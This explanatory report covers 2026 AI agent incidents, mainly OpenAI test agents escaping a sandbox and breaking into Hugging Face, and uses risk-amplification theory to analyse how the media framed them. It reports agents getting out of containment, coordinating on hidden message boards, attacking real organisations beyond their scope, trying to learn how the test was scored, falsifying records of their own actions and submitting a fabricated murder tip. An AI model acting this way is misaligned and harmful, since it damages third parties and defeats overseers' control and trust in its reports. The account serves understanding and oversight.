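# Why AI incident reports are amplified or dismissed, and what that does to oversight

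## What happened in the AI agent incidents of 2026, and who reported them

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. An agent incident occurs when an agent does something unauthorised or harmful that its operators did not intend. Between July and September 2026, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) all reported that agents they were responsible for had acted against real computer systems or real people. Some readers took the reports as proof of danger, some as proof of negligence, and some as advertising.

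The definition depends on what the operators intended. If a criminal uses an agent to attack a bank, the agent is doing what its operator wants, so the event is a crime committed with a new tool and doesn't count. Failed attempts do count, because an agent that tries to break into a website during a test has acted without authority even if it fails. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, keeps a public monitor of AI events. Its *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) uses a similar idea, listing the event because malfunctioning AI systems directly caused unauthorised access.

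Outsiders cannot normally see a company's test logs, so an incident becomes public only when somebody who noticed it speaks up. The company may report it, or a victim may discover the intrusion before the company knows its agent has got out. Evaluators, the organisations that test models, can catch an incident in their own tests or investigate someone else's. Governments have announced incidents, employees have talked to reporters, and independent researchers have found traces that agents left on public websites. The largest case of 2026 became public through several of these sources, and each added facts that the others lacked.

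### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face is a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an intruder had entered part of the infrastructure behind its service, and that an autonomous agent system had run the whole campaign, leaving more than 17,000 recorded events. The company had found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no tampering with the public models it hosts. It had reported the attack to the police. It did not know which AI model was behind the attack, which at that point looked like a crime by an unknown attacker.

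OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a security alert flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's research network. According to OpenAI's later technical report, staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own clean-up, and its investigators had independently found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies' records match, so the central fact of the case does not rest on OpenAI's word alone.

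On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, were responsible. It had been running them on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can exploit security flaws. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals and left off the filters that guard its products. The agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated computer system, with no direct internet access. They got out through a previously unknown flaw in an internal server that supplied software packages, then entered Hugging Face's systems using stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws. In updates a week later, OpenAI added that the unreleased model was a research prototype never meant for the public, and that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. At about the same time, Hugging Face published a far longer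 account, which ran to 23 pages according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

The fullest reports came on 26 August, when OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, each published an investigation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traced the story back to the spring:

- On 12 May an agent that lacked a file for a training task left a note on the package server asking other agents for it. Others found the notes and began to answer, and the server became an improvised message board.
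- By 26 May agents had reached the internet. An internal team saw some of this activity at the time.
- On 4 July heavy agent traffic knocked the server out. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board, and resumed its cybersecurity tests.
- On 8 July agents set up a new board and found another way onto the internet.
- From 11 to 13 July they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, copied some private data and gained administrator-level access to parts of its network.
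- From 13 to 19 July agents broke into OpenAI's own research systems, and this finally set off the alert that led staff to the rest.

According to the technical report, on 27 June security staff had already linked suspicious scanning to an ExploitGym run and to the message board, and advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

METR investigated what the agents had done and why. Two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, spent six days at OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including each agent's chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the board, all of which OpenAI had meant to keep apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000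 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 agents later joined the attack. Of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part. Some agents coordinated others, and one sent out hundreds of assignments. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agent's own actions, though every instance METR found was a small trial.

These numbers are estimates. There was so much material that the investigators used AI agents for much of the reading, though they describe the agents as often unreliable, and they could not query the model that had done most of the damage. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information, but METR took no payment and reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what its text notes. The finding that hundreds of agents cooperated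 in the attack would hold even if any one count were far off.

### The cases that came out in September

METR's remit did not cover whether the Hugging Face incident was part of a wider pattern, but others soon reported evidence that it was. On 4 September, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective described about 17,000 agent posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents had used the site to share ways to cheat on tasks and get around OpenAI's restrictions. Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known of the episode for weeks, and OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters had reported it, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Fortune*.

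On 23 September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters at the United Nations that OpenAI agents had broken into a government health data portal in June. The agents had read non-public information and gained the ability to write to file servers, according to *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026). On the same day, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published evidence of attacks on two other Australian public bodies, the open-data site Data USA and the University of New Mexico's digital library. Transluce tied two of these cases directly to the group of agents behind the Hugging Face attack. It also found what it called strong evidence of similar activity as early as March, and signs that it had continued until at least 16 September, after OpenAI had tightened its controls. As an outside lab, Transluce had to infer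 from traces whose agents were involved, so the dating and attribution are less certain than in the Hugging Face case, where both companies compared their logs.

OpenAI next disclosed, on 25 September, that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. The agents had access to the images because the company trains models partly on anonymised user data. OpenAI also said that its models had taken information from the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, without any sign of a security breach. Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026), in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, counted more than 15 OpenAI incidents made public in the two months since July, ranging from spam-like messages to the Hugging Face break-in. Outside researchers had uncovered many of them.

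TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had sent notices to over 100 organisations by 26 September. The notices concerned "misaligned agent activity", a much broader category than break-ins, so their number is weak evidence of how many recipients had lost anything.

### Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Fortune (2026) reported that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic published the result on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which described three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three different organisations. The cause was more mundane than at OpenAI,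 as Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. A wider search brought the total to four incidents by September, all in tests built by the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

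AISI, which tests advanced models for the British government, was both the evaluator and the operator in its case. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in early August, said that its security team had noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July, during a routine cybersecurity test. Staff found 19 actions outside the intended scope, in 10 of 122 runs with seven models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of those actions. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get the maintainer of a real software project to accept code, and the maintainer rejected it. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI considered this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. AISI found no evidence of harm. It had given the agents internet access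 on purpose and had switched off some safeguards. Out-Law noted that it had never explicitly told the agents what they must not do online.

Seetharaman and colleagues reported that the Hugging Face incident also prompted Google and Meta to search for similar behaviour by their own agents, and that both companies said they had found it.

### What is still disputed about why the agents acted

The two reports of 26 August differ on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI said a primary driver was cheating by looking up solutions online. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

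Each ExploitGym task asks the model to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken into the target. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, and their chains of thought show that they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way. Hugging Face might hold records of other ExploitGym runs that could reveal how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check transcripts, so the flags the agents already held would have passed.

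METR has the better evidence on this point, and some of it comes from OpenAI's own post. OpenAI reported that most agents already had the correct flag and that many kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding it, when they had little reason to steal the answer. The disagreement matters for prevention because keeping answers off the internet would not stop agents that are studying the scorer.

A larger dispute is over how far the tests' unusual conditions explain the behaviour. OpenAI has a fair case that they explain a good deal. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. When it later reran the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise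 infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

Transluce's cases fit that explanation poorly, because the agents were doing ordinary data retrieval and turned to hacking when a public page did not give them what they needed. Anthropic's own test also weakens its simulation explanation. When its researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic nonetheless judged the behaviour narrow, because each case involved a single Claude instance that was working on its assigned exercise and did not try to conceal its actions.

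At OpenAI, many agents wrote in their chains of thought that the attack was out of scope or unethical but joined it anyway, while a few refused. METR attributes the decision to join to the agents' belief that the board's research would be useful and to their general inclination to help their "peers". OpenAI suspects that training taught the agents to behave this way, since both complex cheating and unauthorised messaging became more frequent during a training run that fed into the main model. METR did not examine the role of training, which was outside the terms it had agreed with OpenAI.

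## How risk signals grow or fade: the social amplification of risk

People's reactions to an accident often have little to do with how much harm it caused. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, proposed an explanation that risk researchers still use. They had noticed that events experts rate as minor sometimes cause massive public concern and heavy economic losses, while the public takes little interest in some hazards that kill many people. They use "amplification" for the process by which communication and social response make a risk signal stronger or more widely felt. Attenuation is the opposite process, in which people and institutions weaken, filter out or ignore a signal.

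### From an event to its ripple effects

The model comes from communications theory, in which a source sends signals through a chain of transmitters to a receiver. Each transmitter picks up some signals and misses others, works out what they mean, and sends on a new message of its own. It can therefore alter a signal twice, once on the way in and once on the way out. Applied to risk, the chain runs as follows:

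1. A risk event happens. It may be an accident or a leak, or just a report that people have come into contact with something harmful.
2. The event gives off signals. A few people experience it directly, but most learn of it from the news or from each other.
3. Stations receive the signals and pass them on. A station can be a scientist, the institution that manages the risk, a news outlet, a campaign group, a public agency or a circle of friends. Every individual who hears the news is also a station.
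4. People respond. They tolerate the risk, avoid it, or act against whoever is responsible for it.
5. The responses have consequences of their own, called ripple effects, such as lost sales, lawsuits, new rules or distrust of a whole industry. Others notice these in turn, and a new round can begin.

In the third step, a station processes only a fraction of what reaches it. It draws inferences using mental shortcuts, attaches values to the result, and checks its interpretation against its peers' views. The message itself can carry facts, inferences, value judgements and symbols. A report of an agent incident might give the number of servers an agent entered (a fact), conclude that such agents are hard to contain (an inference), call the company careless (a judgement) and use the phrase "rogue AI" (a symbol). Kasperson and colleagues suspected that adding or removing symbols was the most powerful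 way to change how people receive a message.

They also named features of information that tend to amplify a risk whether or not the information is accurate. One is volume, since repeated stories draw attention to a problem and revive memories of earlier failures. It is unclear whether reassuring stories can cancel out frightening ones. Another is public disputes between experts, which make people doubt that anyone understands the hazard. A third is drama. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a report that a hydrogen bubble could blow the head off the reactor within two days raised fear around the world.

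Filtering can start before the public hears anything. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed the risks of ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain. The agency knew that leaded petrol also released significant amounts of the chemical into the air, but it concentrated on contaminated food and groundwater because people were already worried about them. So journalists and politicians heard about cancer risks from food and water, but not from air.

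Ripple effects can reach people who had no part in the event. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of its Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French producers were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, fell by more than 25%. A ripple effect can also raise the physical risk. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and startup are the riskiest phases of operation.

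### Signal value and Three Mile Island

Three Mile Island is the standard example of amplification because its direct harm was so small. Kasperson and colleagues judged that nobody was likely to die from the radioactivity it released. Yet the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, brought stricter regulation and hardened public opposition to nuclear power.

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who co-wrote the 1988 article, had offered an explanation a year earlier in *Perception of Risk*, published in *Science*. He and other psychologists had asked people to rate dozens of hazards on many characteristics, and found that most of the ratings reduced to two dimensions. One was dread, which is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. The other was how unknown the hazard seemed, which is high when it is new, invisible or slow to show its effects. Nuclear power scored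 high on both. Slovic argued that people take an accident involving such a hazard as a signal about what else might go wrong.

Signal value is how much people think an event reveals something new and worrying about a whole class of risks. A train crash can kill many people and still have a low signal value, because people understand trains and learn little from the crash about the next one. A small accident in a reactor or a genetics laboratory can have a high signal value if people conclude that the operators do not understand the system or cannot control it. Slovic therefore concluded that it may be worth spending more on preventing high-signal accidents than their direct harm would justify.

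Kasperson and colleagues suggested that if officials resign on grounds of conscience, people may infer that managers are hiding something. If chemicals spread beyond the boundary of a waste site, people may infer that managers are not in control. The second example resembles the Hugging Face intrusion, in which agents got out of a test environment that OpenAI had built to hold them. Agent incidents also involve a new technology whose developers disagree with outside investigators about why the agents acted as they did. On Slovic's account, both features should give such incidents a high signal value even when they do little damage.

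But signal value describes what people infer from an event, and that inference can be wrong even when the signal value is high.

### Attenuation and hidden hazards

The 1988 examples of attenuation were indoor radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt, and aflatoxins, potent carcinogens found in peanut butter. All were well documented, but the public showed little interest in them. Kasperson and colleagues did not regard attenuation as a malfunction, because people cannot attend to every risk they meet in a day and have to ignore most of them. The danger is that they will also ignore a serious risk. The ripple effects are then reversed, because protective measures that a stronger signal would have prompted are never taken.

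Roger and Jeanne Kasperson developed this side of the framework in *Hidden Hazards* (1991), an essay on why societies can overlook serious hazards until they cause great damage. Some hazards stay hidden because they are diffuse and slow, so no single moment looks like an event. Others stay hidden because a society's values lead it to downplay the harm and emphasize the benefits. Some fall mainly on poor or remote communities that the people in charge rarely see. Hazards can also stay hidden when their main damage comes through ripple effects, which conventional risk assessment leaves out, or when a technology changes institutions and ways of life faster than a society can work out how to respond.

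Several of these descriptions could fit AI agents. An agent that breaks a minor rule on thousands of websites causes no single event that looks like an accident, and each site's owner sees at most one odd visit.

Attenuation is much harder to study than amplification because a fully attenuated event may leave no public record, while an amplified one leaves newspaper stories, court cases and new laws. Researchers therefore mostly see cases where the attenuation eventually ended, which probably makes attenuation look rarer and more temporary than it is.

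### Tests of the framework

Renn, Burns and colleagues published the first large statistical test in the *Journal of Social Issues* in 1992. They studied 128 hazard events in the United States, from common causes of death to rare catastrophes and natural disasters, and used the Nexis news database to measure how much press coverage each received. Panels of experts and students judged the events' physical consequences, how risky they seemed, how the public was likely to respond, and what wider effects could follow.

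The results showed that the volume of press coverage rose roughly in line with an event's physical consequences, which gave little support to the idea that the press covers risks at random. Perceived risk and the likelihood that groups would mobilise depended more on how many people had been exposed to the hazard than on how many it had killed or injured. Events that people could blame on incompetent management by a company or agency caused particular concern. If the same holds for AI, public reaction may depend more on how many organisations the agents reached than on how much damage they did.

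Apart from the press coverage, much of the test's data consisted of people's judgements about the events. These people may have known which events had become famous, and that alone could have produced some of the correlations. The researchers also could not show that coverage caused concern, since editors may equally have been responding to concern that already existed.

Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025), in *Media amplification under the floodlight*, had much better data on one part of the chain. Earlier studies had usually picked a famous scare and searched for stories about it, which makes any scare look large. Bryce and colleagues instead collected 271,854 articles published by 17 national US news outlets between January 2000 and July 2021. Each article used the word "risk" and at least one related term, such as "hazard" or "threat". Software grouped the articles into topics by which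 words tended to occur together. The researchers then removed seasonal patterns and long-term trends and looked for days with abnormally heavy coverage. A story counted as a signal event if it had at least two such days within 30 days, each with at least 15 articles.

Only 14 events in two decades passed the test. They included the Iraq war, Hurricane Katrina, the 2008 financial crisis, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and several stages of the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage of these events made up about 3% of the articles and lasted 40 days on average. The 2009 swine flu outbreak and the 2014 Ebola outbreak did not pass.

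Technology accounted for only 6% of the risk news and one signal event, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Data breaches at companies such as Target, Yahoo, Equifax and Sony drew more moderate attention. An agent incident often looks like a data breach to the victim, so this suggests that a break-in alone would not normally stay in the headlines for months. But the data stop in July 2021, before the public had much experience of chatbots, so they may be a poor guide to how editors treat AI now.

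Bryce and colleagues also measured a form of attenuation that single-story studies cannot detect. As COVID-19 took over the news, coverage of the opioid crisis and of women's health fell, although neither problem had gone away. They call this crowding out. A signal can fade because a bigger story broke in the same week, even if nobody judged the signal unimportant.

Their study covers only part of the framework. It left out local news and social media. It also did not compare coverage with harm or test whether coverage changed what people believed. "Amplification" here means an abnormal volume of news, so heavy coverage of a deadly pandemic counts as amplification even if every article was justified.

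### What critics object to

That ambiguity led to the oldest complaint about the framework, which the anthropologist Steve Rayner made in a commentary in the same journal issue as the original article. Saying that society has amplified a risk seems to imply that the risk had a correct size, which society then distorted.

Kasperson and colleagues had tried to answer this criticism in advance by denying that there is a "true" risk that can be distorted. They argued that public reaction can even correct the experts, who usually multiply the probability of an event by its direct harm and leave out indirect harms such as lost trust. This reply is only partly convincing. The framework was meant to explain why the public reacts strongly to risks that experts call minor, so it already used the expert estimate as a baseline. That is tolerable for a radiation leak, because experts can measure the dose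 and estimate the deaths, but no comparable estimate exists for AI agents. Calling a signal about them "amplified" can describe how it grew stronger as it passed from station to station, but cannot show that people ended up too worried.

Critics also say that the framework describes reactions without predicting them. Almost any outcome fits, since an analyst can always find one station that strengthened the signal and another that weakened it. Bryce and colleagues cite several researchers who complain that it lacks clear criteria for deciding whether amplification has taken place. Its originators called it a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether it would ever predict specific controversies. Defenders can point to the 1992 results on exposure and blame, patterns that could have failed to appear. Still, after nearly four decades, the framework is more useful as a checklist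 of places to look than as a theory for forecasting the reaction to a particular incident.

The third complaint is that the framework predates social media. In 1988, most people learned of events through a small number of newspapers and broadcasters. "The Social Amplification of Risk" included personal networks among its stations but acknowledged that relatively little was known about how they worked. On social media, news outlets and personal networks merge, because readers republish stories and journalists find stories in what readers post. Platforms are easy to add to the list of stations, but it is harder to preserve the sequence in which an event leads to news and news leads to a public response. In the German wiki case, outside researchers and the press spoke before OpenAI, the institution managing the risk.

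### Earlier applications to AI

For years, AI risk was amplified without an accident. On Twitter between 2007 and 2018, the risk that people associated with AI was mostly existential risk, the possibility that AI wipes out humanity. That association became popular only after the last quarter of 2014, and it came from experts taking public positions. The timing fits, since the physicist Stephen Hawking warned in a BBC interview that December that AI could end the human race. The ripple effects included new research institutes and companies as well as government interest, so they were not all losses like those that followed Three Mile Island.

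The evidence that experts drove the change comes mainly from the content and timing of tweets, because nobody traced how the messages spread between accounts. Twitter users are also a poor sample of the public. Even so, the episode makes the reaction to the 2026 incidents harder to interpret, because many people had heard experts warn about uncontrollable AI long before they heard of a real agent breaking into a company, and could see the incidents as confirming a danger they already had in mind.

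Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, examined whether worries in the news carry over to the public. They collected 56,468 Korean news articles that mentioned generative AI from the web portal Naver, dated January 2023 to June 2024, and 68,393 of the most-liked reader comments. They used a language model to sort both sets into topics, then compared the topics with definitions of 22 AI risks. For this comparison, they converted each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and used cosine similarity to measure how closely two vectors point in the same direction. They treated scores of 0.5 or more as meaningful.

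The articles were mostly about business, robots and semiconductors, while commenters moved on to short selling, smartphones and cryptocurrency losses. Cybersecurity was the risk closest to the articles, with a similarity score of 0.576, but it was not among the top five for the comments. Misuse ranked first there at 0.507, and the labour market fourth at 0.483. Kim and Jung conclude that the risks the media amplified had limited influence on public discussion.

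The study supports a weaker conclusion fairly well, that readers do not simply repeat the agenda of the articles they comment on. The evidence for anything stronger is limited because misuse, industry disruption and governance were in the top five for both groups, and several of the comment scores were close to or below the threshold. Similarity also shows only that a text is about a subject, so an article praising AI as a defence against hackers could score as high on cybersecurity as one warning of AI attacks.

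### A false murder tip in Philadelphia

An incident that became public in October 2026 is an example of attenuation. On 18 July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about one of the killings.

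The website was the first station. The tip was marked as spam, and the site never forwarded it to the police. This protected detectives from junk, but it also meant that nobody at the police department had any reason to wonder where the tip had come from.

Forwarding it might not have helped. A detective would have seen a tip from a member of the public and, if it led nowhere, would probably have assumed it came from a crank. Nothing in Fortune's account suggests that the police could have recognised it as the work of an AI model. In the framework's terms, the signal could have passed through the filter and still been impossible to decode. The same problem affects more serious cases. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* indicates that two of the three organisations that Claude had hacked had not detected the intrusions on their own.

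Anthropic was the station best placed to understand the signal, since it had the records of what its model had done, but its searches that summer were for something else. The July review covered cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's wider search, which covered about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. On 9 September the company reported that it had found no other cases as severe as its four known break-ins. A false tip is much milder than a break-in, so that statement could be accurate whether or not the search had found the Philadelphia run. As with the fumigant in 1984, the question the assessors asked limited what everyone further down the chain could learn.

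Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. Police officials met the company's representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026). The police then made the case public before Anthropic released its own report, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) shows.

The signal then grew quickly, although Anthropic and the police gave it very different weight. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, listed submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour. It did not name the organisations involved, which Anthropic said was at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It described the impact as minimal, whereas the police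 statement referred to real victims and grieving families.

Reporters could choose either version. The local station Fox 29 led with the spam folder in *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* (Wilson, 2026). The headline *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip* (Sinkewicz, 2026) put the invented testimony first. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) stressed the police's anger and the months that passed before they were told.

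The direct harm was still close to nil, as it had been in July. But the public now knew who the sender was and had someone to blame for the delay, and Renn, Burns and colleagues had linked blame, among other things, to public concern in 1992. The ripple effects reached Washington, where Anthropic briefed the White House on all its cases involving government agencies. They also led the company to cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, though Anthropic was responding to the whole group of cases and not to Philadelphia alone.

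## How news coverage selects and frames an incident

The reporters who covered the false murder tip in Philadelphia worked from the same few facts, but one led with the spam folder and another with the anger of the police. Framing goes further than this difference in emphasis. Researchers often start from a 1993 definition by the communication scholar Robert Entman, in which framing an event means making some aspects of it prominent to promote a view of what the problem is, what caused it, who is morally at fault and what to do about it. A single story may do only some of these.

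Emphasis can change how big an incident seems without telling readers whom to blame. A headline about the 17,000 events in Hugging Face's logs makes the intrusion sound bigger than one about the few datasets the intruder reached. An editor can look up and correct a factual error, but not a frame. In *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, the newsletter writer ndurner objects that the Austrian broadcaster ORF described ExploitGym as a test in common use across the industry, when it is an academic benchmark. ORF could correct that and still keep its headline about an AI breaking out and hacking another company's platform.

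### Three versions of the same intrusion

The table below gives three accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion. Every sentence in the second column is defensible given what OpenAI and Hugging Face have reported.

| Frame | How the story runs | Cause | Culprit | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI went rogue | AI models escaped from an isolated test, picked a target on the internet and broke into it. No human told them to. | What the models can do and tend to do | The AI, and anyone building stronger versions | Ways to control or stop such systems, or a halt to building them |
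| A company lost control of a test | OpenAI reduced its models' safeguards and set them hacking tasks. They got out, and OpenAI took days to notice that they had broken into another firm. | Weak containment and monitoring | OpenAI | Audits, testing standards and liability |
| A program followed its instructions | OpenAI asked a hacking tool to hack. The tool found a flaw in the one connection it had and kept going. | The goal and permissions that people gave it | Whoever set up the test, or nobody in particular | A better test set-up and ordinary security practice |

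Most published accounts mix these frames. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) calls the incident an early example of an AI system that has "gone rogue", since no human knew of or approved the break-in, but adds that the models kept running on OpenAI's computers. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* focuses on the company, saying that OpenAI lost control of its models and failed to notice for several days. Mogull's *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked* (2026), an article from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, states the third frame in its title. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, combined the last two frames in an essay, arguing that getting round network restrictions and hacking servers are exactly what these systems are for, and that the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness.

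The idea that the program followed its instructions is only partly accurate. OpenAI had told the models to pursue complex attack paths, so hacking was the assignment. But according to *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), the test's instructions also limited each agent to the flaw supplied with its task. Many agents wrote in their chains of thought that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. Newport was writing before the August investigations made those transcripts known.

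"Rogue" has a similar problem, because people use it to mean either acquiring a goal of one's own or acting without permission. The models did only the latter, pursuing the goal OpenAI gave them by routes that were off limits. ndurner cites another commentator who called them "means-misaligned" but not "ends-misaligned".

Olle Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, thinks the milder description is itself deeply misleading, because the system in a classic thought experiment about dangerous AI also keeps the objective its makers gave it. A reader commenting on Newport's essay made much the same point, citing the "paperclip maximiser", an imagined AI that wrecks the world in pursuit of a harmless goal. The fact that an AI kept its assigned goal is therefore less reassuring than Newport thought.

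### What the headlines and their critics said

Newport collected several early reports. *The Wall Street Journal* called the breach "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares", *The Hill* wrote that OpenAI's agents "went rogue", and the Associated Press joked that James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*, had warned us. ndurner found that Deutsche Welle also used "went rogue" and that *Fortune* said the models had autonomously decided to hack another company. ndurner also lists a headline in which *TIME* asked how OpenAI "lost control" of a model, though that wording puts more responsibility on the company than on the model.

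Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* concluded that national media had mostly adopted the framing of OpenAI's announcement. Its evidence was two headlines, one from CNBC and one from the local station ABC7, though ABC7's attributed to OpenAI the claim that the technology had acted on its own. All these lists come from people illustrating a complaint, so they show that the rogue frame appeared in prominent outlets in several countries, but not how common it was. A headline can also be a poor guide to its article. The title of NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong* continues "How an OpenAI Model Went Rogue", but in the article the computer scientist Justin Cappos explains that models pursue their assigned goals by any available means, and that competition gives companies little reason to adopt safety controls on their own.

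The critics' main complaint was that describing the models as rogue shifts blame away from OpenAI. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, said that switching off safeguards is a human decision. Johannes Klingebiel, who works at a Bavarian media lab, told Straight Arrow that OpenAI was in effect blaming the model when it should have said that it had messed up its own experiment. He added that reporters repeat such storytelling because they have to work fast. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, is now at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group. In the institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, she says that basic engineering practice could have prevented the incident, and that attributing autonomy or intent to the models lets OpenAI escape responsibility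 while making its products look powerful.

NPR also interviewed Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, who considered the incident the most autonomous use of a language model for hacking so far. He compared the test to locking a student in a room for the weekend with orders to be as bad as possible, then finding that the student had left to burgle the teacher's house for the answer key. In the analogy, whoever locked the door and went home is at fault, but it also reflects a fact that Cools's account leaves out, that nobody at OpenAI had chosen Hugging Face as a target. OpenAI's decisions explain why an attack was possible, but not why it fell on Hugging Face.

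### The dispute over "AI civilizations"

The argument about wording was fiercest after OpenAI and METR published their long technical reports on 26 August. Three days later, Patel retold them in what he called plain English. In his version, three secret "AI civilizations" rose and fell inside OpenAI: the agents that built the first message board, the agents that hacked Hugging Face, and the agents that broke into OpenAI's own systems. Patel compared the agent that started the second board to Philip of Macedon and the agent that took over from it to Alexander the Great. He wrote that the agents became "giddy with excitement" when they discovered each other.

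The neuroscientist Anil Seth called Dwarkesh Patel's account dangerously misleading. Seth argued that agents are software, so they experience nothing and cannot die. He said the wording matters because it distracts attention from the lax containment that let the attack happen, makes people misunderstand why the agents acted, and encourages calls for AI rights. The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) reprinted the core of Seth's argument and endorsed it in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, adding that Patel had mixed sound and fanciful material so thoroughly that readers could not separate them. The economist Christian Catalini, quoted in Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, wanted readers to look at money instead, since companies in a race have a strong incentive to neglect anything that slows them down, including security.

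Patel replied in an addendum that he would not hesitate to call an alien species a civilisation if its members set up a secret channel, organised themselves into hierarchies and knowingly gave up their own chances for a shared goal. He saw no value in avoiding the language of intention when describing behaviour that is "impossible to make sense of without these concepts".

Separating feelings from goals resolves much of this dispute. Calling the agents "giddy" attributes an experience to them, and no transcript could show that they had one. Saying that "the agents were trying to learn how the scorer worked" attributes a goal, and METR's own explanation of the attack relies on goals and beliefs of that kind. Those beliefs help to explain why many agents kept attacking for days after they had the correct flag. Seth's comparison of an agent to water finding its way down a slope does not help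 to explain the agents' behavior, because it would apply equally well to those that joined the attack and to the few that refused.

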